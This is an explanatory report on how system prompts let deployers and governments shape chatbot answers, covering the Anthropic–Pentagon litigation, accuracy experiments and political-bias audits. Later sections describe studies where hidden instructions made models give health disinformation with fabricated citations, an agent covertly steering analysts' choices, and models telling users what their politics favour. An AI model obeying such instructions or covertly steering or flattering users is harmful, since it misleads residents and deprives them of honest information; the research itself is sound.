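The courts also disagreed about the motive. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces Katsas's argument that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025, and acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin answered a similar argument by noting that the Pentagon had also tolerated the usage limits for two years. It acted the day after Amodei's public refusal, and a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Katsas offers a plausible reason for the Pentagon to stop using Claude, but his reasoning explains much less well why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from buying it for work unrelated to the military, a measure that was part of the case before Lin.

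On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 statute stands. Lin ruled against the government-wide ban but left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

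### Buying, attaching conditions and coercing

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits a government's power over private speech, and the limits depend on what the government is doing. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, a government cannot pass laws against certain kinds of speech but may send a message through its spending. When officials award or end contracts, courts weigh the government's interest in running its affairs against the contractor's right to speak. Lin declined to use this more lenient test because Trump and Hegseth had gone far beyond ending a contract, but she found that Anthropic would have won under it too.

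US courts also generally allow a government to choose what it says in its own name, which is the safest legal basis for agency control. The county may therefore tell its chatbot to recommend vaccination or not to discuss candidates, since residents will understand the answers as the county's.

The law is stricter when a government uses money to influence what others say elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving government money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court held that a government may define what its money pays for but may not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside the funded programme. By that reasoning, a federal agency can specify how its own chatbot answers questions about race, but it would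 have much more trouble defending a contract that also required the vendor to change its consumer product. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (TPAF, 2026) made a related argument in support of Anthropic, accusing the Pentagon of imposing unconstitutional conditions "outside relevant contracting".

Trump's order stays mostly on the permitted side of this line. It covers what agencies buy, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. But both principles concern how developers build a model, and the same weights may serve an agency and the public. A vendor that complies through a prompt can confine the change to government users, while one that complies through training changes the answers of everyone who uses that model. Claude Gov shows that a vendor can maintain a separate government version, but a smaller company, or one with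 a smaller contract, may find it cheaper to train a single model that meets the government's requirements. A court might treat that choice as the vendor's own business decision, so the 2013 case may offer the public little protection.

The law treats threats differently from conditions. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its views. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed, holding that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade people but may not coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing views the government dislikes. When Trump signed his order, he encouraged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). That remark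 reached well beyond the government's own tools, but on its own it was persuasion, whereas Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings carried a penalty. Lin cited *Vullo* when she rejected the Pentagon's claim that a dispute over contract terms could not involve speech at all.

FIRE et al. go further and argue that Claude's safeguards are a form of expression, like a newspaper's choice of articles, so the Pentagon's demand to remove them amounted to compelled speech. A customer who asks for a different product compels nobody if the vendor can refuse and lose only the sale, but Lin accepted evidence that the measures against Anthropic could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Both courts treated Anthropic's public advocacy as protected speech but did not decide whether a system prompt or filter is protected too. If vendors won that point, they could also use it to resist laws requiring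 them to publish their prompts.

An agency can also configure a chatbot without public scrutiny. The neutrality principle in Trump's order forbids developers to build in ideological judgments that users cannot see, and the order's disclosure provisions apply to vendors. The order does not require an agency to show the public the instructions it adds to a chatbot after buying it.

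## How much do system prompts change factual accuracy?

A system prompt can change how many of a chatbot's answers are true. It can tell the model to admit uncertainty, set the tone or length of its answers, supply facts newer than its training data, or require it to use sources. An agency that wants a more accurate chatbot has to know which of these methods suits its problem. Researchers have run controlled experiments on warnings about doubtful information and on answer length, but the evidence on newer facts and on sources comes mostly from individual cases.

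### How much models differ to begin with

Models differ widely in accuracy before a deployer adds anything. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, measures these differences with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test yields an accuracy figure, a hallucination rate and a net score from -100 to 100. Right answers raise the net score, wrong answers lower it equally, and abstentions count as zero.

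Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The best models now do much better. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions most models had come to find easy, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The gap between those two figures implies that Fable 5.2 got about 12% of all the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to answer correctly.

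GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy and had a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rates, at 4% each. Artificial Analysis also counts partly correct answers in the denominator, which can lower its rates. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model can answer few questions correctly and still have a low hallucination rate if it often declines to answer.

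A new model version can also change these figures even if the deployer's prompt stays the same. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The county could see fewer wrong answers after such an upgrade and wrongly credit an instruction it had added the same week.

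An instruction to abstain can also achieve less when the model already guesses rarely. It might turn many wrong answers into admissions of ignorance if the model guesses on 59% of the questions it cannot answer correctly, but only a few if the model guesses on 4%.

### Telling the model to admit uncertainty

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. The county then tells it to abstain when unsure. The model now gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 30. The table shows these invented figures alongside a third case, in which the model abstains on 30 questions picked at random.

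| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 20 |
| Abstains when unsure | 55 | 15 | 30 | 55% | 33% | 40 |
| Abstains at random | 42 | 28 | 30 | 42% | 48% | 14 |

The instruction removed 25 wrong answers but also five right ones. It worked because the model could usually distinguish its unreliable answers from its reliable ones. A model that couldn't do this would abstain at random, losing 18 right answers to avoid 12 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate would still fall by half, but residents would be worse served than before. A vendor that reports only a lower hallucination rate has therefore not shown that its prompt helps, so the agency should ask for the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

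The better setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones makes sense only if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. An agency can instead multiply the number of wrong answers by c, its own estimate of the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. The model that always answers then scores 60 − 40c, and the cautious one scores 55 − 15c. These scores are equal when c is 0.2, so the cautious setting is better whenever a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

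A model's guesses can be useful when the user is able to check them. A librarian trying to identify a half-remembered book can check each suggestion in seconds and may save an afternoon of searching. Guesses also help a clerk who wants leads to verify or a writer collecting ideas for a quiz. Abstention is better for questions where people act on the answer without checking it, such as where to vote, when an appeal is due or how much of a medicine to take.

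When errors are harmful enough, even the cautious setting may be worse than not answering. If sending one voter to the wrong polling place does as much harm as nine correct directions do good, the first setting scores -300 and the cautious one -80. The county would do better to have the chatbot answer no polling-place questions and link to the official lookup page, which would score zero. That score assumes that abstaining does no harm, which is roughly true if the chatbot supplies the link. If it abstains without the link, the resident may ask a neighbour or another chatbot instead, so abstaining can do harm too.

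### Warning the model that the question may contain errors

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested a related instruction in a study published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025: a one-line caution that the information given to the model might be inaccurate. According to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where the team worked, the researchers wrote fictional patient cases, each with one invented disease, symptom or test. They submitted the cases to the models first without guidance, then with the caution.

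A study reported by Medical Economics (2025) tested six models on 300 cases. Without a caution in the prompt, the models accepted or elaborated on an invented detail in up to 83% of cases. They often confidently explained conditions that do not exist. With the caution, errors fell "nearly in half", according to Eyal Klang, a senior author.

It is unclear whether the caution was in the system prompt or the user's message. Mount Sinai describes it as a line "added to the prompt", and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds* places it at the start of the prompt. Either description could fit both. The difference matters to a deployer because Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that some models follow an instruction less reliably when it is in the system prompt. A county that puts the same line in its system prompt might get a smaller or larger benefit.

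When the same team later repeated the test on GPT-5, the model adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*). A "single mitigation prompt" cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. An agency that tested the two models without a prompt would have preferred GPT-4o, but might have chosen differently after testing both with the instruction it meant to use.

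Every case in the 2025 study contained a fabrication, so a model that doubted every unfamiliar term would have scored perfectly. The error rates therefore do not show how often the caution would lead a model to dismiss a rare but real disease, which matters in everyday use. A hospital could measure this by including genuine rare conditions in the cases and counting how often the model accepts a fabrication and how often it dismisses a real condition.

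The models are also out of date, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 as its flagship several times. Newer work suggests that the underlying weakness lasted at least into 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, on a February 2026 study of nine models and more than a million prompts, reports that language models can repeat false medical claims found in realistic hospital notes or in health discussions on social media. Short reminders also still have some effect. Nordqvist's *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (2026) describes an experiment in which they cut harmful choices by 20 open-weight models from 16.6% to 10.1%, though it tested obedience to unsafe orders and not belief in false facts. None of these figures describes the flagship models of late 2026. They justify trying a caution, but a deployer would have to measure its effect on the model it uses.

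### Setting tone and length

Deployers often ask for short answers because many people read them on a phone and longer output costs more. The best evidence that this can reduce accuracy comes from *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI company Giskard. The experiment compared neutral system prompts, which asked the model to answer the user's questions, with system prompts that asked for brief answers. Each set contained several wordings so that the result would not depend on one phrase.

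Many of the questions presented satire as news. One asked which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a far-right party, won the elections. In a sample wrong answer, the model named Italy and described a secret agreement between the French and Italian leaders. To answer correctly, the model had to identify the story as false. The benchmark covers English, French and Spanish. Three other language models graded each answer by majority vote.

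Le Jeune and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Asking for brevity caused a statistically significant drop in performance in 11 of them, by up to 20%. The other six showed no significant change. They suggest that an instruction to be brief leaves a model too little room to explain why a claim is false. This is plausible, since a correction takes at least a sentence, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. A request for a few words may also signal to the model that a simple answer exists.

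How confidently users spoke affected accuracy about as much as the deployer's instruction did. When users stated a false claim with confidence instead of asking whether it could be true, 10 of the 17 models became significantly worse at rejecting it, by up to 15%. Anthropic's models and the largest of Meta's Llama models resisted this pressure, and Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* presents this as a sign that developers can address the problem in training. If so, training might also make a model less sensitive to requests for brevity.

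Phare's figures are out of date, because the models tested are from 2024 and early 2025 and do not include reasoning models, which work through a question before writing the reply. A reasoning model can think at length and still answer in one sentence, so asking for short answers may reduce its accuracy less. Le Jeune and colleagues expected reasoning models to fail in different ways. A county can reduce the risk with little effort by asking for short answers "unless the question contains a mistake", then checking whether that wording works.

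A developer may also set answer length without telling its customers. In August 2025, Tommy Hughes extracted what appeared to be the message that OpenAI added to GPT-5 requests through the API. It set the level of detail to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10 unless the customer or user asked for something else. Willison could not confirm the text but thought it was probably accurate, and GPT-5 gave the same number when he asked. A county that did not specify a length might have received rather short answers. Phare predates GPT-5, so it cannot show whether the setting made those answers less accurate.

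A prompt's format can matter as well as its length. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test resembled an exam. It required a choice between four letters, told the model not to draw on its own knowledge and suppressed clarifying questions. A patient would normally describe the symptoms in a message and could answer a follow-up question. Their objection means that a published error rate describes a model together with its instructions, though it does not prove that the product is safe. A deployer that imposes a rigid format on a chatbot may get a different error rate from one that lets it ask follow-up questions.

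There is less evidence on the effect of tone. Phare varied the user's tone and the length of the model's answers, but not the tone of those answers. A warm or formal tone need not change the facts in an answer, but it can affect how readily a reader believes a false claim.

### Supplying facts newer than the training data

A model's training data ends at some date, but the model can still repeat later facts if its prompt includes them. The simplest example is the current date, which no model can learn in training.

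The system prompt of Claude Opus 5 includes a notice from Anthropic about the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shows how a developer can handle a more complicated case. The notice lists their release on 9 June 2026, their suspension on 12 June, the end of the export controls on 30 June and the return of access on 1 July.

Anthropic then tells the model that this notice is its only source for these events. Without that sentence, a model might treat its lack of any record of them as evidence that they hadn't happened. Because the notice may itself go out of date, Anthropic also tells Claude to search for newer information when it can, and otherwise to suggest that the user check Anthropic's website.

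No published experiment measures how much this notice improved Claude's answers. The improvement could be nearly total for the few questions it covers, because a model without the notice or a search tool could only guess or abstain. The notice doesn't help with any other events after training. Average accuracy over thousands of general questions would hardly change, even if every user who asked about the suspension got a correct answer.

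The county could use the same method when it moves a polling place the week before an election. It would put the old address, the new address, the date of the change and a link to the official page into the system prompt. This text would have to be correct, because a model may repeat an outdated address as readily as the models in Omar's experiments accepted invented diseases because the case they were given mentioned one. Someone at the county would need to be responsible for the list and remove entries when they expire.

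The supplied facts also help only in products whose system prompts include them. A county chatbot built on Opus 5 through the API would not have the notice unless the county copied it into its own system prompt. Users could then get a correct description of the suspension on Anthropic's website and a denial of it from the same model on the county's website.

### Requiring sources

A deployer who wants a model to use sources can connect it to a search tool or a set of documents and tell it to answer from them, which gives it new text to read. If the deployer only asks for citations, a model with no access to documents has to produce the citations from memory, and it can invent them.

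Anthropic's Claude Code uses documents in this way. In October 2025, Willison intercepted its system prompt and found an instruction for the model to answer questions about Claude Code by fetching the official documentation. He wished that ChatGPT and Anthropic's own chat product did the same, because models are bad at describing the products they run in, as their training data predates the latest version. This approach needs less upkeep in the prompt than a notice like the one about Fable 5, since Anthropic can update the documentation and the model will read the current text.

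The effect of telling a model to search depends on the quality of what it finds. In July 2025, xAI discovered that people who asked Grok 4 for its surname were getting bad answers. Grok has no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which an earlier version had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. An instruction to cite a named, reliable source, such as the county's own register of polling places, avoids this problem better than a general instruction to search.

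Citations alone are weak evidence of accuracy. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models on 100 questions about orthodontics and checked their citations against the research databases PubMed and CrossRef. By design, 45 of the questions named something that does not exist, so any substantial elaboration on it was unsupported. The study also separated errors by their likely consequences. A single hallucination rate counts a fabricated citation, which wastes a clinician's time, the same as a fabricated treatment protocol, which could change what the clinician does to a patient.

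None of the experiments described here compared a model's accuracy with and without a requirement to cite sources. The reason to require citations is therefore that they let a person or a program check the answer. A program can confirm that a link opens a page on the county's site, and a person or program can then compare the address given on that page with the one in the answer. If nobody checks, the citation may only make a wrong answer look well founded.

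### Instructing a model to give false answers

A prompt can also override a model's knowledge. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, tested how easily a deployer could turn a commercial model into a source of health disinformation. They used the API to give five models system-level instructions to answer health questions incorrectly, in a formal and scientific tone. They then asked each model ten questions twice.

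| Model | False answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 20 |
| Llama 3.2-90B Vision (Meta) | 20 |
| Grok Beta (xAI) | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 8 |

In all, 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation. The models produced false claims, including that vaccines cause autism, that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. They also fabricated references to reputable sources, as the researchers had instructed (University of South Australia, 2025). These references and the scientific tone of the false answers could make them seem reliable to readers.

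Ten questions is a small sample, and asking each one twice does not produce twenty independent tests. Even so, 20 out of 20 for each of four developers' models leaves little doubt that the method worked at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet partially resisted, which shows that the outcome was not inevitable, and Modi took this as proof that developers can build effective safeguards. The team also built a working prototype in OpenAI's GPT Store, where the public can share customised versions of ChatGPT, and found existing tools there that gave out health disinformation.

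All five models are now old, so these rates don't give precise estimates for their successors. However, Anthropic's own findings about Mythos 5.1 show that the problem has not disappeared. Prompts can also slant a model's answers to political questions, sometimes without introducing a false statement. Whether a model refuses to give a false health answer depends partly on safety training and filters, which can also block legitimate questions.

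The experiment shows that the accuracy of an agency's model depends heavily on who can edit its system prompt. One edit could make a model that scores 79% on AA-Omniscience give false answers to a whole category of questions, and residents would see no warning. The county should therefore restrict who can change the prompt, both on its own staff and at its integrator, and keep a record of every edit.

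### What a prompt cannot supply

A prompt can suppress a model's knowledge more easily than it can add to it. In the abstention example, the number of right answers fell from 60 to 55. A better-worded prompt might have preserved some of those five, and might have corrected a few of the 40 original errors if the model had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it. It could not have corrected errors about facts the model had never learned, unless it supplied those facts or a way to look them up.

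Suppose the county moved a polling place after the model's training ended, and a resident asks where to vote. An instruction to be accurate does not give the model the new address. An instruction to be brief may make it leave out a warning that polling places change. If the county requires a source but provides no search tool, the model may attach an invented link to the old address. An instruction to admit uncertainty can produce "I don't know", but only if the model recognises that its information may be out of date. For the model to give the right address, the county has to put it in the prompt or connect the model to the register that contains it.

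## How far do system prompts shift answers to contested questions?

If a resident asks a county's chatbot whether voters should have to show photo identification, there is no agreed correct answer, but researchers can still measure how much the reply changes when the system prompt changes. Anthropic, which instructs Claude to be even-handed on politics, reports that its prompt can make a "substantial difference" to Claude's responses but is not foolproof. Outside researchers have since measured how large such differences can be, and three failures of xAI's Grok in 2025 show what can happen when a bad instruction goes into a public chatbot.

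### Seven models and twelve personas

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models a political questionnaire under 13 system prompts. Twelve of the prompts told the model to adopt the beliefs of a persona. The personas were economically left-wing, economically right-wing, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, each in a moderate, a stronger and an extreme version. The extreme left-wing persona, for example, treats all wealth as theft. The thirteenth prompt was a baseline with no political content.

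The questionnaire had 70 statements, and the model had to respond to each with one of five labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Bućan and colleagues ran every combination ten times over two days in May 2026, which gave 7 × 13 × 70 × 10 = 63,700 responses. They converted these into scores from 0 to 100 on four axes and focused on the economic axis (free-market to left-wing) and the society axis (traditional to progressive).

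On average, every extreme persona moved the models in the direction it described. The largest shift was on the axis from authority to liberty, where the extreme authoritarian persona lowered the average score from about 56 to about 6. Averaged over all twelve personas, the models' distance from the baseline ranged from 24 points for DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 to 33 for Kimi K2, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 29 and GPT-5 at 31.

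To check whether a long prompt disturbs a model's answers regardless of its content, Bućan and colleagues gave the DeepSeek model a persona of similar length with no ideology. The model's scores moved by 4 points, compared with an average of 38 for the four extreme political personas.

Six of the seven models started on the economic left, so they had further to move to reach the right-wing target than the left-wing one. The extreme right-wing persona moved the models by 52 points and the extreme left-wing one by 38, but they ended up within 12 points of the right-wing target and within 8 of the left-wing one. A researcher who reported only the size of the shifts could mistake the effect of the starting positions for greater responsiveness to right-wing prompts.

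A political instruction can also affect subjects it does not mention. In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues wrote four personas with views on economics and government but none on social tradition. The models' scores on the society axis still moved, and every model scored on the traditional side under the authoritarian, right-wing persona. A deployer who tells a chatbot to take a firm line on crime might therefore also change what it tells residents about family policy.

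### What 88% of the variance means

Bućan and colleagues summarise their results with a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in a set of scores among its possible causes. In the invented example below, two models answer under two prompts, and a higher score means an answer further to the left.

| | Right-wing prompt | Left-wing prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 80 | 50 |
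| Model B | 24 | 84 | 54 |
| Average | 22 | 82 | 52 |

Each prompt's average is 30 points from the overall average of 52, while each model's average is 2 points from it. Variance depends on the squares of these distances, so the prompt's share is 30² ÷ (30² + 2²), or 99.6%, and the model's share is 0.4%.

In the real data, the persona accounted for about 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, while the model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%. Most of the remainder, about 8% and 5%, was interaction, meaning that models reacted differently to the same persona. The table would show an interaction if the left-wing prompt raised Model A's score by 60 points and Model B's by only 30. An agency comparing these seven models would therefore learn more from how each one responds to instructions than from its scores without any.

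The figures are shares of the spread in this experiment, so they do not mean that the prompt changed 88% of the answers. A different choice of prompts would have produced different shares.

### Why ordinary prompts probably shift answers less

Bućan and colleagues chose personas that spanned the political range, and they acknowledge that this partly explains the high figure. If the two prompts in the table were mild and separated the scores by 4 points instead of 60, each prompt's average would be 2 points from the overall average, the same as each model's. Prompts and models would then each have a 50% share, even though the models followed the prompts as closely as before. A county prompt that asks for polite, short answers has much less political content than any of the twelve personas, so there is no reason to expect its share to be 88%.

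The low share for model identity is harder to dismiss. If one developer had trained its model to resist political personas, that model would have stayed near its baseline while the others moved, and the share for model identity would have been larger. None of the seven models resisted like this. However, five were less left-wing on economic questions under the extreme left-wing persona than under the next milder one, so stronger wording does not always produce a stronger effect.

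The answer format may also have exaggerated the shifts. The models chose the neutral label 38% of the time without a persona and 2% of the time under the extreme left-wing persona. In ordinary conversation, a model can describe both sides or attach conditions to its opinion, which a single label can't show. To test whether the format had suppressed refusals, Bućan and colleagues gave the DeepSeek model the option to refuse, and it did so only 5 times in 420. This shows that one model would usually adopt the persona, but not what any of the models would write in their own words.

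The instructions were also very explicit. A model that answers like a revolutionary after being told to be one is playing the role the deployer asked for. A vendor that wanted to influence the public would more likely use subtle instructions, which the experiment did not test.

In another audit, Sakhawat and colleagues gave 26 models three questionnaires. According to Bućan and colleagues, the audit found that model identity explained more than 90% of the variance. This is compatible with the results above because Sakhawat and colleagues kept the persona the same and varied the wording of the questionnaire. If everyone in the invented example used the left-wing prompt, the 4-point gap between Models A and B would be the only difference left to explain. An agency choosing between models that will run under the same neutral prompt should therefore consider their default positions. An agency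 that wants to know what a finished product will say should first find out what its prompt contains.

### Describing the user in the system prompt

A deployer can also slant answers without giving the model any opinions, for example by telling it who its users are. Neumann and colleagues generally found more bias in models' descriptions of demographic groups when this information was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. They defined bias as the gap between the most and least negative descriptions of the same group given to different audiences, averaged over all groups.

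Whether information about the user appeared in the system prompt or in the user's own message made the most difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and practically none for GPT-4o mini, the smaller of the two OpenAI models. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that political centrists often "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand" when the system prompt said the user was a nationalist, and accused them of protecting an unequal economy when it said the user was a socialist. When the users introduced themselves as a nationalist or a socialist, both got nearly the same neutral description of centrists as people who take ideas from left and right.

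For the ranking task, Neumann and colleagues compared the models' rankings using Kendall's τ, a measure that is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

In one scenario about priority for an organ transplant, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four cases A, B, C, D when the user's message said that the user was Black. When the system prompt said so instead, the model ranked them A, C, B, D and wrote its explanation in an imitation of Black American speech. The user's race should have had no bearing on who needed the organ most. One of the six pairs of cases changed order, so Kendall's τ between the two rankings is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

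However, the two conditions differed in wording as well as position. The user's message only stated an identity, such as "I am a socialist", while the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction could explain much of the hostility towards centrists, because a model might take it as a request for a socialist's opinion of them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the combination of placement and wording than about placement alone. To isolate the effect of placement, a researcher would have to put exactly the same words in both places.

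It is still a warning to deployers, because the system prompt contained no political opinion and its purpose sounds harmless. If a county tells its chatbot to adapt to conservative or progressive neighbourhoods, the chatbot might describe the same policy differently in each.

### When people follow the agent

A slanted answer does more harm if people act on it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code. They had to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. In doing so, they made four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. One decision was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

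Anthropic used a hidden system prompt to tell an agent to favour one randomly chosen option in each decision, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article from the German AI news site KIberblick. The prompt also told the agent to be honest, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the evidence clearly pointed the other way.

The analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time. That preference was assigned at random, so the figure would have been about 50% if the agent had had no influence. Few analysts seem to have noticed this influence. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's full paper on the trial, reports that 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

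The evidence that the agent affected that recommendation is weaker. Its preference between expanding and ending the programme shifted the analysts' recommendations by 17 percentage points, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.069). The agent may still have influenced the recommendations through the earlier steps. In an exploratory analysis, predictions based only on its assigned preferences were right for 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so it carries less weight than a plan registered in advance.

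None of the decisions was political. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, describes the task as relatively low-stakes and "pretty value-neutral", and suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them. Most analysts probably have no strong feelings about measuring crops by the hectare, but many residents already have firm opinions on voter identification. The 86% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many residents a slanted chatbot would persuade.

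This effect is more relevant to an agency's own staff. A county analyst evaluating a job-training scheme makes choices much like those the participants made, and may have no settled view on most of them. Lasser imagines a government using the effect openly, with voters choosing parts of a system prompt that guides all its agents. She also warns that this could make officials' decisions too uniform, so that a single mistake would spread everywhere.

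### What else moves the answers

The system prompt and the user both influence how a model answers a contested question. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with models from six developers. The scripts on each topic differed only in the views that the user revealed in small talk, which Timoneda assigned at random. The user then asked a question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda used three of the models through their APIs and ran the other three locally, so the long system prompts of the consumer products did not apply. However, developers may add their own text to API requests.

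Two of the six models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also scored all the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). A model might favour its own answers, but Timoneda's main results held with either model's scores alone. GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position, and its average score ranged from 8.4 for liberal users to 4.8 for conservative ones. Google's Gemma 4 never took a position. Claude Opus 4.8 took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Grok 4.3 mostly declined, but when it answered, it gave strong conservatives the answer they wanted and strong liberals an answer near the middle of the scale.

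These differences cannot come from a simple inability to stay neutral or to adapt. All six models adjusted their opinions when users revealed how they felt about pineapple on pizza, and all six condemned Nazism even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, a factual question, Grok's average score for agreement with the scientific consensus fell from 9.6 out of 10 when the user had revealed nothing to 6.8 for a strongly sceptical user. The other models stayed close to the consensus when they took a position, though Gemma often declined to give sceptics an answer.

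A new model version can also change this behaviour. Timoneda used the same abortion script in February 2026 with Grok 3, which adapted to both sides. By July, Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. Grok 3 took a position in only a small minority of its early replies, so some of its averages rest on few answers. Timoneda could not tell from outside whether xAI had intended the change. A simple average would have hidden the change, because Grok 3 scored 5.1 and Grok 4.3 scored 4.7 when refusals were counted as neutral.

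The language a model writes in also affects its answers. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. They trained a program to distinguish the two sides, then used it to place each neutral passage between them. A model's neutral point has moved with the language if, for example, its "neutral" text on immigration is closer to its own case in favour when it writes in Greek than in Thai.

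Language-related differences accounted for 62% of the systematic variance in these neutral points, topic for 26% and model-related differences for 12%. But systematic variance made up only 12% of the variance between individual passages, so language-related differences explain about 7.5% of the total (62% of 12%) and model-related differences about 1.4%. The other 88% lies between passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language, in response to requests that varied in genre and in the aspect of the topic they mentioned, as well as in phrasing.

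This 88% is unrelated to the 88% that Bućan and colleagues attribute to personas. They measured scores on a forced-choice questionnaire under strong political instructions, while Amayuelas and colleagues measured free text written without any persona. Such percentages depend heavily on what the researchers chose to vary.

Amayuelas and colleagues found no language in which answers were consistently further to one side. Most of the effect of language depended on the topic, so a deployer could not cancel it with a single correction for each language. They used one set of translated phrases for all the models, and a different translation might have changed the results. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) supports the general point, reporting that language, the phrasing of the instructions and the answer format each made a statistically significant difference to most models' scores on political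 questionnaires.

Two residents who ask the county's chatbot about photo identification could therefore get different answers under the same system prompt if one wrote in Spanish or had mentioned going to a gun-rights rally. A vendor that tests its prompt with one English question from an anonymous user would miss both effects.

### Grok in 2025

In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt not to use sources that accused Elon Musk, who controls xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Verge's *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’* reports that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, blamed an unnamed employee who had come from OpenAI. He said the employee had changed the prompt without approval "because they thought it would help". Babuschkin added that xAI kept the prompt visible because users should be able to see what it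 was asking Grok to do. xAI withdrew the instruction after users pointed it out.

The instruction excluded part of the evidence from Grok's answers rather than prescribing an opinion of either man. Such an omission is harder to notice than a prescribed opinion, because an answer built from the remaining sources can look complete. Users caught it because they could read the prompt.

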